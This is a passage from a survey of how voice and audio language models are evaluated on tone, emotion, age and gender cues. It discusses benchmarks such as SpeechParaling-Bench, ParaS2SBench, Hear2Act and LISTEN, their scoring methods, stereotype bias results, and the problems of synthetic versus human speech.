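Jin and colleagues found that their method improved replies from five audio models, in both automatic measures and 240 human judgments. One of those measures shows how a metric can build in a standard:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(e_i - d_i)$$

N is the number of words in the reply, and e and d are the weights that a published word list gives each word for concern and for personal distress. Words outside the list count as zero. The full index then lowers the score for repetition, excessive length and poor fit with the context. A plain answer with no listed words scores zero, even if the user wanted a plain answer.

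A third possibility is to judge the reply by the system's role. Sharing the woman's fury might suit a companion app, but is odd from the airline's own agent. The case for this standard is that people know what to expect from a role, and a composed professional is often easier to deal with than an emotional one. In *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (2025), people playing a voice assistant answered negative emotions mostly neutrally and showed more range when the user was happy. The paper recommends neutral but supportive replies to negative emotion, rather than mirroring or heavy artificial empathy. Under this standard, a gushing reply from an airline agent is an error even if the caller likes it.

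The user could also decide what counts as fitting, since the reply is for them. The woman may want sympathy or the fastest possible rebooking. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) let people choose between a human and an AI for emotional support, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute text conversation, only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. The same reply may therefore suit one user and not another for reasons that can't be found in a recording. Judging replies by user preference would count any unwelcome reply as an error, even a well-meant one, but would accept a harmful reply that pleased the user.

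### Gender, age and stereotypes

A voice also suggests the speaker's gender and age, and some researchers reward models for adapting to these. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, give an example in which a fitting reply to a request for gym clothes suggests sports bras and leggings to a woman and tank tops to a man. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, object that the user never asked for this tailoring, and that one benchmark may reward it as personalisation while another penalises it as stereotyping. They think models should adapt to age or gender only when the user explicitly asks.

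BASIS-Bench tests eight models that accept speech and answer in text. In one part, a model chooses between a continuation that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it, so choosing each half the time is balanced. With elderly speakers, Qwen3-Omni chose the stereotype in 53.1% of cases when it had only the voice, and in 85.3% when the prompt stated the speaker's age. It identified 88.1% of elderly voices when asked, so it could detect age but made little use of it. Voxtral identified only 13.4% of elderly voices, and it chose the stereotype in 48.8% of cases from the voice alone and 75.7% when the prompt gave the age. A model may therefore look fair because it misses or ignores the speaker's age, and making it more sensitive to voices could make it more biased.

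*Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) tested five speech-to-speech models in three languages, pairing male and female voices with passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine and neutral subjects. Every model inferred the speaker's gender from the content, not the voice. When the two clashed, the worst model got the gender wrong in 90% of cases. A system that seems to adapt to the speaker's gender might therefore be adapting to a stereotype about the topic.

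The reply to the objection is that some cues change the right answer. Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models*, contrast a request for a good restaurant, where gender shouldn't matter, with "What are my sex chromosomes?" They put 1,151 questions to six LLaMA-Omni models in four male and four female voices. The models gave male and female voices much the same answers, even where the answer should depend on gender. On questions with stereotyped options, five of the six significantly favoured the male-stereotyped one. But the chromosome question is a weak example, because a voice can't show which chromosomes a speaker has, and a model can explain the usual possibilities without guessing.

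A child's voice is a better example. If a seven-year-old asks how many sleeping tablets to take, an answer suited to an adult is dangerous. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) introduces a test set of 70 questions about child safety, each recorded once in a child's voice and once in an adult's. Children don't ask for a child-safe answer, so the rule that adaptation needs an explicit request seems too strict here. Unlike the choice of gym clothes, which relies on a guess about what women like, this caution is based on what can hurt a child. Ambilduke and colleagues make a similar distinction in their own test, where the answers for children and adults differ because of cognitive development, not social stereotypes.

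Models still need to tell children from adults. In BASIS-Bench, Voxtral correctly classified 92.2% of adult voices but only 14.4% of children's. But when asked to suit the answer to the speaker, models tended to use the child's style for everyone. With audio instead of a transcript, they chose the right style 61.1 percentage points more often for children and 47.2 points less often for adults. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) tests only speakers under 13, so it can measure how often a model mistakes children for teenagers or adults, but not how often it mistakes teenagers or adults for children. Mistaking a child for an adult puts the child at risk, while mistaking an adult with a high voice for a child leads the model to talk down to them.

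### Who sets the standard

In practice, the researchers who write the judge's instructions decide what counts as a fitting reply. The *EchoChat* prompt describes the judge as strict and trained in counselling psychology. In *SpeechParaling-Bench*, the judge must predict human preference, but the prompt doesn't specify whose, and a counsellor and a stranded passenger may well disagree about the same reply.

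The amount of empathy people prefer also changes with the setting. Jin and colleagues had nine reviewers listen to 77 dialogues and rank three replies to each: the original line, one that prioritized emotional support, and one with more moderate empathy. Both alternatives usually beat the original, which was often unsympathetic. Reviewers preferred the moderate reply for IEMOCAP, a collection of long conversations between two people, and the openly supportive one for MELD, which comes from the sitcom *Friends*. Only 22 of the dialogues were from MELD, so this is tentative evidence that no single amount of warmth is always right.

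There is less evidence on how culture affects which replies are fitting. *SpeechParaling-Bench* has parallel Chinese and English queries, but the same judge applies the same criteria to both. The benchmark can therefore show that a model does worse in Chinese, but not whether Chinese speakers want a different reply. To test that, researchers would need listeners from each culture, and would have to report how much their ratings differ as well as the average.

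### Is it safe to reward warmth?

Users may like a warm voice that does them no good in the long run. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o, in one of three ways: by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. Participants were asked to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the engaging voice was instructed to express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions when that felt right, while the neutral voice was instructed to stay composed whatever the user felt.

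People spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusted for time spent, emotional dependence on a five-point scale was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. So the engaging voice did not in itself make people more dependent. The advantage of both voices faded with heavier use, and at high levels of use the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text.

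Heavy users were generally lonelier and more dependent. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Adjusting for time also hides one possible route to harm, since the engaging voice kept people talking longer.

Shi and colleagues analysed 28 days of conversations from what appears to be the same trial. Daily use shifted people's preferences for personal matters from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues from this trial that people can come to rely on an AI without having sought emotional support from it. By contrast, Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers found that these bonds can be meaningful, but the studies did not establish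 true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

This evidence is a good reason not to award marks for warmth as such, though it doesn't show that warm voices are harmful. A rubric can give full marks to a plain answer when the user wants one, and deduct marks for sympathy that only prolongs the conversation. A test of single replies still can't detect reliance that builds up over weeks.

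### SpeechParaling-Bench

*SpeechParaling-Bench* tests both how well a model follows instructions about its voice and how well its replies fit emotionally. Its 1,001 items cover more than 100 vocal features, from a hoarse voice to a contemptuous tone. In the control task, a model reads out a sentence in a specified voice. In the variation task, the voice has to change within the sentence, for example from a whisper to normal volume. In the situational task, the user says something without giving any instruction about tone, and the model has to reply in suitable words and a suitable voice. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the queries, a synthesiser spoke them, and the researchers checked them by hand.

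Gemini 3 Pro compares each reply with one from a fixed baseline system, which is Doubao in Chinese and Gemini Audio in English. For situational items it considers relevance, fluency and the fit of the voice. A win earns 1 point and a tie half a point, so a score of 50 out of 100 means that a system did as well as the baseline. These are the scores of five systems from 2025, all older than GPT-Live, with Chinese first and English second:

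| System | Control | Variation | Situational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 71.9 / 28.1 | 54.1 / 22.5 | 58.2 / 46.1 |
| GPT Audio | 35.6 / 46.4 | 63.3 / 52.9 | 40.2 / 57.7 |
| Gemini Audio | 29.6 / 66.5 | 29.2 / 61.1 | 23.0 / 52.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 14.2 / 12.5 | 35.0 / 7.9 | 44.6 / 20.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Realtime | 4.7 / 6.8 | 5.8 / 5.0 | 49.3 / 48.6 |

Qwen3-Omni-Realtime almost never beat the baseline at producing a requested voice, but nearly matched it on situational replies. Producing a voice on request and replying fittingly therefore seem to be separate abilities. Suitable words may also have earned many of the situational points.

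The baseline's own score needs care. It is an average of the baseline's results against the other systems, with more weight on stronger opponents:

$$S_B = \sum_k S_{B,k}\,\frac{S_k}{\sum_j S_j}$$

Here S with the subscripts B and k is the baseline's score against system k, and S with the subscript k alone is that system's score. On the Chinese situational items, Doubao beat Qwen3-Omni-Realtime by only 50.7 to 49.3, since the two systems' scores against each other add up to 100. Doubao's listed score of 58.2 makes its lead over Qwen3-Omni-Realtime's 49.3 seem larger.

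To check the judge, people compared 416 pairs of replies. Their choices ranked the five systems in the same order as the judge in English (Spearman rank correlation 1.00). In Chinese, two neighbouring systems swapped places (0.90). These results support the judge's ranking of the systems, but they don't measure how often the judge and a person agreed on a single pair.

The researchers also examined Gemini Audio's situational replies in Chinese by hand and judged 67 of 190 (35%) to be failures. They attributed 29 of these failures (43.3%) to the model ignoring the user's voice, as in the sarcasm case. In the rest, the model misunderstood the user's intent, gave a stock response or failed to play its role. In one role-play failure, a user laughs and says, "Long time no see, come in and sit, I've missed you so much!" The benchmark requires the model to answer as the friend, but Gemini Audio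 replied that the two of them sounded very close and that it was glad they had reunited. Some confusion about who is speaking to whom is easier to excuse if the model is judged as an assistant.

The 43.3% figure is inexact because the categories overlap. The researchers' comments on a stock response and on a misunderstood intent also fault the model for overlooking an intimate tone and a laugh. The analysis covers one system in one language, and that system had the lowest situational score in Chinese. Many queries also reveal the speaker's feeling in their wording. For example, a model could respond well to "This service attitude is absolutely terrible, I demand a refund!" from the transcript alone.

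### Hear2Act: when tone should change what an assistant does

Sometimes the right response to a tone of voice is an action. If a customer says "Okay, sounds good" with obvious reluctance, an assistant that books the flight has made a mistake, however gentle its voice. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests this with tasks that have a known best answer, so no judge has to decide whether a reply was fitting.

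The benchmark has 480 scenarios, ten in each of 48 areas such as flights, insurance and childcare. Each starts with a request and has three needs that the user doesn't mention at first: a firm requirement, a strong preference and a milder one. A user who asks for a cheap flight might also require a nonstop one and prefer a short journey and daytime travel. Each scenario offers 11 options. Eight cover every combination of met and unmet needs, a ninth meets all three but is worse in some other respect, and two break the original request. The assistant can ask a question, recommend an option or confirm one, and succeeds if it ends with the best option within 20 turns.

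The simulated user has two versions, which express preferences differently. If the assistant offers a night flight, the explicit version says, "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." The other version says only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. From the hesitation, the assistant can tell that it should ask before booking, but not that the user prefers daytime travel. Both versions openly reject an option that breaks a firm requirement.

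Two people listened to 100 clips from each of two speech synthesisers and judged whether the user was satisfied. They were right 92% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 85% of the time with one synthesiser and 76% with the other. With the second, it identified only 64% of the dissatisfied users, whom an assistant most needs to notice.

The full experiment had 54,240 runs, with two models that accept audio and five text models. These are the average success rates of the two audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni and the older Qwen2-Audio:

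| What the assistant receives | Need shown by tone | Need stated in words |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% | 52.3% |
| Audio and transcript | 15.1% | 49.8% |
| Transcript and an emotion classifier's label | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| Transcript and the model's own note on the audio | 39.6% | 51.1% |
| Transcript and the user's true state | 40.5% | 50.0% |

Access to the audio made almost no difference, although Qwen2.5-Omni could usually detect dissatisfaction when asked about it directly. In the fourth row, the model first listened and wrote a sentence on whether the user seemed satisfied, then chose its action from that sentence and the transcript. It then succeeded nearly as often as when it was given the true state. When the user stated the need in words, none of the extra information helped.

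The text models showed the same contrast. Knowing whether the user was satisfied raised their average success rate from 26.9% to 63.7% when only the user's tone revealed the need, and from 66.4% to 72.7% when the user stated it. In the tone condition, models with this knowledge asked 4.3 questions per conversation instead of 1.8 and settled on an inferior option in 26.7% of runs instead of 69.7%.

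Part of this gain may come simply from encouraging the models to keep asking questions. In a smaller test on 48 scenarios, the text models succeeded in 34.8% of runs without any label and 68.1% with the correct one. With a label that always described the user as dissatisfied, they succeeded in 53.3%, which is more than half of the improvement. The researchers didn't test the audio models with a note written from the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much of the jump from 15.1% to 39.6% came from the sound of the voice. The success rate also ignores how many questions the user had to answer within the 20 turns, so an assistant could get full marks even if it annoyed someone who had happily said yes by continuing to question them.

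## Test items that pair one transcript with different voices

Because the user's words did not reveal any dissatisfaction, *Hear2Act* could show that assistants missed the hesitant tone. Many test items lack this control. In *SpeechParaling-Bench*, for example, the wording of an angry demand for a refund already expresses the anger. A system can identify the emotion in such items from the words alone, so a high score on them, however many there are, is no evidence that it can hear emotion in a voice.

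The remedy is to use same-words pairs, in which two recordings share a transcript but differ in delivery and so call for different replies. Yang and colleagues, the source of the gym-clothes example, built their benchmark ParaS2SBench mainly from such pairs. In one pair, a user says "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house", once happily and once angrily. A fitting reply shares the happy user's excitement but asks the angry user what worries them about the mall. A system that uses only the transcript receives the same input both times.

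Even with neutral wording, the test needs a second recording of the same transcript in a different emotional tone. If every user who mentioned the mall were happy, a model that is cheerful with everyone would get full marks.

A good pair needs words that don't reveal the speaker's state, in a situation where that state should change the reply, and few sentences meet both requirements. Collections of acted speech often use sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", which reveal no emotion but give a model little to respond to.

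### How ParaS2SBench makes its pairs

Yang and colleagues had a language model write candidate sentences, each with two contrasting ways of saying it. The pairs cover emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. For emotion, they asked for remarks that people could make with opposite feelings, on 20 topics from travel to childhood memories. For sarcasm, they asked for remarks that look entirely positive in writing, without giveaways such as "yeah right" or words in capitals. For age, they asked for requests that an assistant shouldn't simply carry out for a child, in words that don't reveal the speaker's age.

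The language model didn't always follow these prompts, so the researchers had it check each candidate in three ways and dropped any that failed. To test relevance, it wrote a reply to each version and judged whether the two replies differed significantly. "Who is the president of the US?" fails, because the answer is the same in any voice. To test plausibility, it judged whether both versions made sense. "I want to get screened for cervical cancer" fails, because it would be odd from a male speaker. To test neutrality, it judged whether the sentence suited one version better than the other. "Wow! That's big news!" fails, because people nearly always say it in surprise.

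These filters depend on the model's judgement. One published age item is "I need instructions on buying stock with my money", though few adults would add "with my money". The sarcasm items read as praise, as the prompt requested, so they are not neutral in the same sense as the others. Each pair still works as a test, because a model that takes the praise literally will get the sarcastic version wrong.

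OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts, which takes a written description of the desired voice, then generated the recordings of the emotional and sarcastic sentences. For age and gender, the researchers used CosyVoice, which can imitate a speaker from a sample. The child samples came from a collection of English speech by non-native speakers. If the adult voices don't share those accents, a model could tell the two versions apart by accent rather than age.

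One automatic check rejected recordings whose word error rate was too high. Another, used only for the emotion items, rejected recordings that emotion2vec, an emotion classifier, scored low. Three people then listened and kept only recordings with the right words and style. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed or how many recordings they rejected.

This produced 300 sentences in each of the four categories, or 1,200 pairs. The researchers added 1,490 recordings of human speech to these, 709 from IEMOCAP and 781 from MELD. They removed lines of fewer than five words and lines where the emotion would not affect the reply. They also looked for human recordings for age and gender, but found too few lines in which either mattered.

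The human recordings come from *Friends* and don't include the same line spoken in opposite moods. The researchers also didn't filter these lines for neutral wording, so the words may reveal the emotion. Only the synthetic part of the benchmark can therefore be used to reliably identify systems that ignore tone.

### Why a tone-deaf model scores 3

ParaS2SBench scores each reply from 1 to 5. A reply that shares a happy user's joy can earn 5, while the same cheerfulness towards a sad user earns 1. If a model gives the same cheerful reply r to both versions of a sentence, its average for the pair is

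$$\frac{s(r, \text{happy}) + s(r, \text{sad})}{2} = \frac{5 + 1}{2} = 3$$

On these pairs, a model that ignores the voice completely averages 3 out of 5, which looks mediocre but passable. A cautious reply such as "Oh, how do you feel about that?" might also average 3, by earning a 3 for both versions.

Yang and colleagues tested systems from 2025 and earlier, and a language model scored the replies from transcripts and descriptions of the voices. They also built two reference systems, both of which speak through gpt-4o-mini-tts. The first is a cascade that transcribes the user's speech with Whisper and ignores the tone. The second serves as an upper bound. It receives the correct transcript and the true label of the user's voice, and uses them to choose the words and tone of its reply.

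| System | Synthetic pairs | Human recordings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with known labels | 4.71 | 4.77 | 4.73 |
| Gemini | 3.45 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4o audio | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.25 | 3.61 | 3.37 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 | 3.22 | 3.44 | 3.29 |
| Cascade that ignores tone | 3.02 | 3.49 | 3.18 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 3.03 | 3.04 | 3.03 |
| Freeze-Omni | 2.68 | 2.95 | 2.77 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.89 | 1.27 | 2.35 |

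The cascade scored 3.02 on the pairs, almost exactly the calculated score. It scored 3.49 on the human recordings, although it had no more access to tone. The overall score combines the two, so the first column better shows whether a system uses the voice.

On the pairs, Gemini scored about a quarter of the way from the cascade to the ceiling, and GPT-4o audio about a sixth. Gemini may have adapted fully to the voice in a quarter of the pairs, or slightly in all of them. An average can't distinguish these cases, but counting the pairs in which both replies scored at least 4 could.

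GPT-4o audio scored higher than the cascade on emotion (3.63 vs. 3.12) but slightly lower on sarcasm (2.96 vs. 3.01), so it apparently got no benefit from the sarcastic voice.

Yang and colleagues also trained Kimi-Audio on this kind of conversation, which raised its overall score from 2.35 to 4.38. Some of the gain could be specific to the benchmark, because the training sentences came from the same procedure as the test sentences, though with different topics and speakers, and the training reward was a copy of the benchmark's judge. But ten people who had never seen the scoring guideline also preferred the trained model, rating its replies 4.30 on average and the original's 2.70. An end-to-end model can evidently learn to use the speaker's voice much more than the untrained systems did.

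### Newer systems, June 2026

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) used a similar design to test GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni. Each system played an agent on a phone call. As an emergency dispatcher, it called back someone who insisted nothing was wrong, either calmly or while crying. As a bank officer, it confirmed a transfer of $8,400 with a customer who sounded calm or frightened. As a recruiter, it spoke to someone who agreed to volunteer, either sincerely or with mocking sarcasm.

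The four systems followed the words instead of the voice in 59 of the 60 calls where the voice should have changed the decision. All four hung up on the crying caller every time.

Three of the four systems could usually detect the tone, however, when the researchers played the opening clip and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was right on every run, for both the marked and the control recordings. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash was the exception. It called the sincere volunteer sarcastic in all 20 runs and the sarcastic one in only 4. As a control, a text model read the same words without the audio. It reported distress in 0 of 20 runs, fear in 0 of 20 and sarcasm in 5 of 20. This is a more direct test of whether the wording is neutral than a filter that asks a model to judge it.

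The calm versions were needed to interpret the results when the researchers told the systems to pay attention to how the caller sounded. GPT Realtime 2 then escalated the transfer in three of five runs for both the frightened and the calm customer, so the instruction had made it more likely to escalate regardless of voice. A stronger instruction, which also forbade acting on the words alone when the voice signalled distress, coercion or insincerity, worked better in the bank scenario. The four systems together escalated 15 of 20 frightened transfers and still approved 16 of 20 calm ones. With the crying caller, however, the systems given this instruction kept the line open in only one of 20 runs.

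Only the caller's first turn has the same wording across calls, because GPT-5.5 wrote the caller's later lines as each conversation went on. The direct questions use only the fixed clips, so they are the stricter comparison. There were only three scenarios with five runs per condition, which is enough to show a failure this consistent but not to estimate how often it would happen on real calls.

*EchoMind* (2025), a benchmark of empathetic conversation, tests understanding, reasoning and conversation using the same neutral scripts, spoken in different vocal styles. If a model replies badly to a tone, researchers can therefore check whether it recognised that tone.

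### Words that contradict the voice

When two recordings share a transcript, the words don't help a model tell them apart. Another design uses words that suggest the wrong answer. If a model gives that answer, the evaluator knows the words misled it.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, included such items in LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion. It has four conditions. In the first, the words are neutral and the voice varies. In the second, words and voice express the same emotion. In the third, they conflict, as in sarcastic lines from television shows. The fourth has no words, only sounds such as laughter and sighs. For the first three, the models answered from the transcript, from the audio, and from both together. These are the percentages correct from audio alone, for models of 2025:

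| System | Neutral words | Agreement | Conflict | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 30.7 | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 22.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
| Always the commonest emotion | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

The last row shows what a system would score by giving the same answer every time. With conflicting or absent words, no model did better than that. To find out whether the models were only guessing, Chen and colleagues calculated how often each would be right by luck, given its own habits:

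$$E = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Here p is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and q is the share of recordings with that label. If 39% of recordings have one label and a model gives that answer 70% of the time, that label adds about 27 percentage points to the accuracy expected by chance. In the conflict condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9% when chance would give 22.5%, so it used some of the evidence. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 36.0% when chance would give 31.0%, which is much closer to guessing.

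Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models labelled many of the conflicting recordings "ridicule" or "frustration", regardless of the specific emotion. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models detected the sarcasm but couldn't identify what the speaker felt. For a voice assistant, detecting sarcasm may matter more, since that is enough to keep it from thanking a sarcastic speaker.

On LISTEN's neutrally worded items, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% from the transcript alone and 34.9% from the audio. This gap is limited evidence of reliance on words, because "neutral" is the right answer for every one of those transcripts, and a model that always gave it would score 100% on the transcript-only test. Giving models the transcript along with the audio provides better evidence. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, although it still had the same recording. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from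 34.9% to 41.7%, so adding the transcript did not mislead every model.

The conditions in LISTEN also use different kinds of recordings. Those with neutral words come from actors reading fixed sentences, while those in which words and voice agree include podcasts and online videos. A difference in scores between conditions could therefore come from the acting, the sound quality or the choice of emotions, rather than from how the words relate to the voice. LISTEN tests only whether a model can name an emotion, not whether it would act on it.

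Conflict items also work for other traits, such as accent and age. Bartelds and colleagues had voices with five accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, and asked the systems to name the accent. GPT Realtime 2 named the right one in at most 1 of 15 runs per voice and usually chose the country in the passage. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus recognised the Indian voice in 13 of 15 runs but the Mandarin voice in none. When older adults read lines written for a small child, GPT Realtime 2 estimated a child's age in all 40 runs. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* introduces VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 synthesised items of this type across ten tasks, and also finds that models tend to give the answer the words imply.

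Items in which the voice conflicts with the words are deliberately unusual. In most speech the two agree, and a listener can sensibly rely on both. A model trained only on conflicts might learn to distrust what people say. Pairs that use the same words in different voices carry less of this risk, since a person might plausibly say either version.

### CAVA and the problem of ambiguous voices

CAVA, a 2025 set of tests for voice assistants, also includes pairs of recordings with the same words. According to *SCENEBench* (2026), an audio understanding benchmark, CAVA covers turn-taking, instruction following, function calling, tone awareness, safety and latency. The pairs are part of the tone awareness tests. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, describe them as emotionally ambiguous sentences from varied social situations, each voiced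 by human actors in two contrasting emotions. The emotions are anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, plus a neutral voice.

Miller and colleagues wanted to use these pairs to test models that act as judges. They kept the sentences but replaced the recordings, because they found that the actors often failed to make the emotion clear. They chose 189 sentences with obviously contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness, generated new speech for them with gpt-4o-mini-tts, and wrote a suitable reply for each version.

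They then asked people to listen to one version and pick the better of the two replies. Seven students who were not involved in the research each judged 50 items. Their individual accuracy ranged from 54% to 72%, and overall they were right in 218 of 350 cases (62%), compared with 50% for guessing. One of the researchers judged 25 items and got them all right.

So the new recordings hadn't removed the ambiguity, at least for people who didn't know the project. The students may have misheard the emotion, or they may have heard it correctly and preferred the other reply, since angry and sad users can both want an apology. The first problem calls for a clearer recording and the second for a more distinct pair of replies, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show which is needed. Because of this ambiguity, a system that agrees with the answer key 65% of the time on these items may be about as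 good as an ordinary listener.

Bartelds and colleagues had clearer recordings. Their five listeners heard the intended distress, fear or sarcasm in all 15 judgments of the marked clips. But they also heard it in 4 of 15 judgments of the control clips, so some of the voices meant to be calm or sincere didn't fully sound that way.

### Synthetic, acted and spontaneous speech

The main advantage of synthetic speech is that a researcher can change the emotion while keeping the words and the speaker fixed. It also lets them produce hundreds of pairs cheaply. But the synthesiser may not produce the intended emotion. *MultiVox* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants that can also see, criticises synthetic speech for this and uses professional voice actors for all its queries. Miller and colleagues chose synthetic speech because they had been dissatisfied with actors' results. With either method,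 listeners need to check the result.

Actors still provide human voices and, with enough of them, more variety. CREMA-D, one of LISTEN's sources, has 91 actors reading 12 fixed sentences in six emotions, which allows many comparisons of the same words spoken differently. But an actor told to sound angry may exaggerate, while real customers are often just curt. Classifier checks can make this worse. Yang and colleagues rejected recordings with low emotion scores, which probably removed some faint but realistic anger along with the failed ones. A model that does well on the rest may still miss mild irritation.

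Some of the remaining emotion is subtle, though. The ten untrained raters were more lenient than the expert annotators, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the raters sometimes mistook a slightly sad voice for a neutral one. If so, a stricter filter would make the labels more reliable but the speech less like what assistants receive in practice.

Spontaneous speech, such as the podcast recordings in LISTEN, is the most realistic. But people rarely say the same sentence twice in opposite moods, so researchers can't collect same-words pairs this way. Spontaneous speech also has no intended emotion to use as the label, so listeners have to supply one. Some human speech is acted rather than spontaneous, including the IEMOCAP and MELD recordings that ParaS2SBench uses as real speech.

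Miller and colleagues checked whether synthetic voices had distorted their results by switching back to CAVA's human recordings. Each model's pattern of successes and failures stayed much the same, with a rank correlation above 0.9. This is reassuring, but one of the three abilities measured was choosing a reply from a written emotion label, which changing the recordings couldn't affect.

One company's voices may also favour its own models. ParaS2SBench tests GPT-4o audio among other systems, but an OpenAI model wrote the sentences and an OpenAI synthesiser voiced half of the pairs. A model trained on similar voices might recognise that synthesiser's version of anger more easily than a person's. The scores show no clear sign of this, since Gemini beat GPT-4o audio on both emotion and sarcasm, but Gemini might have won by more with other voices.

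Researchers could test whether the ranking depends on the synthesiser by having a second company's synthesiser speak the same sentences. In a similar check on written material, Miller and colleagues replaced Gemini's annotations with GPT's, and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Bartelds and colleagues avoided the most obvious conflict by using voices from ElevenLabs, which makes none of the four systems they tested.

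### What to publish with each item

Other researchers need the audio itself, because a synthesiser can read the same script differently each time, even with the same description of the voice. Yang and colleagues found gpt-4o-mini-tts so unstable that they generated ten versions of each reply in their training examples and picked the best by hand. If a licence prevents republication, a benchmark can at least list the exact clips it used.

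Evaluators also need the transcript to check the recording for missing words and to run a text-only model on every item. If that model often guesses the emotion correctly, the words are not neutral. The intended label should come with a note of which recordings form a pair and whether the label is the emotion the speaker was asked to express or the one listeners heard.

The detail most often neglected is listener agreement for each recording. The number of people who heard each clip as intended is much more informative than a statement that three annotators approved the whole set. Listeners should answer separately what the speaker seems to feel and which reply fits, because the CAVA sentences show how easily the two questions are confused. Later researchers can then remove the recordings that listeners disagreed on and check whether the models' ranking changes.

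## Scoring the words from a transcript

The most common way to score a spoken reply is to have a text language model grade a text version of it. The grader may compare the text with a reference answer or check it against a rubric, but it does not receive the audio. How well this works depends partly on where the text comes from.

### Two texts of the same reply

Many speech-to-speech models write their answer as they speak it, and an evaluator can save that text. The alternative is to run the model's audio through a speech recogniser, as *URO-Bench* does. The two texts usually match, but either can mislead. Suppose a caller asks a pharmacy's voice agent how many drops to take, and the right answer is fifteen:

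| Model writes | Caller hears | Recogniser writes | Grade from model's text | Grade from transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fifteen | fifteen | fifteen | pass | pass |
| fifteen | fifty | fifty | pass | fail |
| fifteen | fifteen | fifty | pass | fail |
| fifteen | a slurred number | fifteen | pass | pass |

In the second row, the model mispronounces the number and the caller takes more than three times the dose, yet the model's own text earns full marks. In the third row, the model says the number correctly but loses a mark because the recogniser transcribes it wrongly. The evaluator has the same two texts in both rows, "fifteen" and "fifty". Comparing them reveals an error, but someone has to listen to the audio to find out whether the voice or the recogniser made it. In the last row, the recogniser gets the word right from context, so both methods miss that it was slurred.

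A recogniser's word error rate is a poor guide to how often the case in the third row will occur. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 recordings of workplace speech with 1,482 marked values, such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. The speakers were people, and a synthetic voice may be easier to transcribe, but the choice of recogniser could still change a model's score when a benchmark's criteria depend on dates and amounts.

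### Varied voices, written replies

Researchers built benchmarks that varied the user's voice before they built ones that judged the model's. VoiceBench (2024) presents questions in different accents, with background noise or with hesitations, which make the words harder to recognise but don't change the right answer. A good speech recogniser handles most of these difficulties, which helps explain why cascades have done well on the benchmark.

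In three other benchmarks, the right answer depends on the voice. SD-Eval (2024) varies the speaker's emotion, accent and age, as well as the background sound. StyleTalk (2024), an early collection of same-words pairs, has the same sentence spoken in different styles, with a different reply for each. VoxDialogue (2025) covers longer conversations and more traits, including speed, volume and emphasis.

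All four benchmarks grade the reply as text, which was reasonable when many models accepted speech but could answer only in writing. A high score on StyleTalk is evidence that a model chose kind words in reply to a sad voice, but not that it could speak them in a suitable tone.

### How Audio MultiChallenge works

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) applies text grading to longer conversations with real speakers. It builds on MultiChallenge, a text benchmark that grades the last reply in each conversation with one yes-or-no question. The audio version has 452 conversations of three to eight turns, recorded by 47 people, with about 15 hours of user speech. The conversations test four abilities and are graded on 1,712 yes-or-no criteria.

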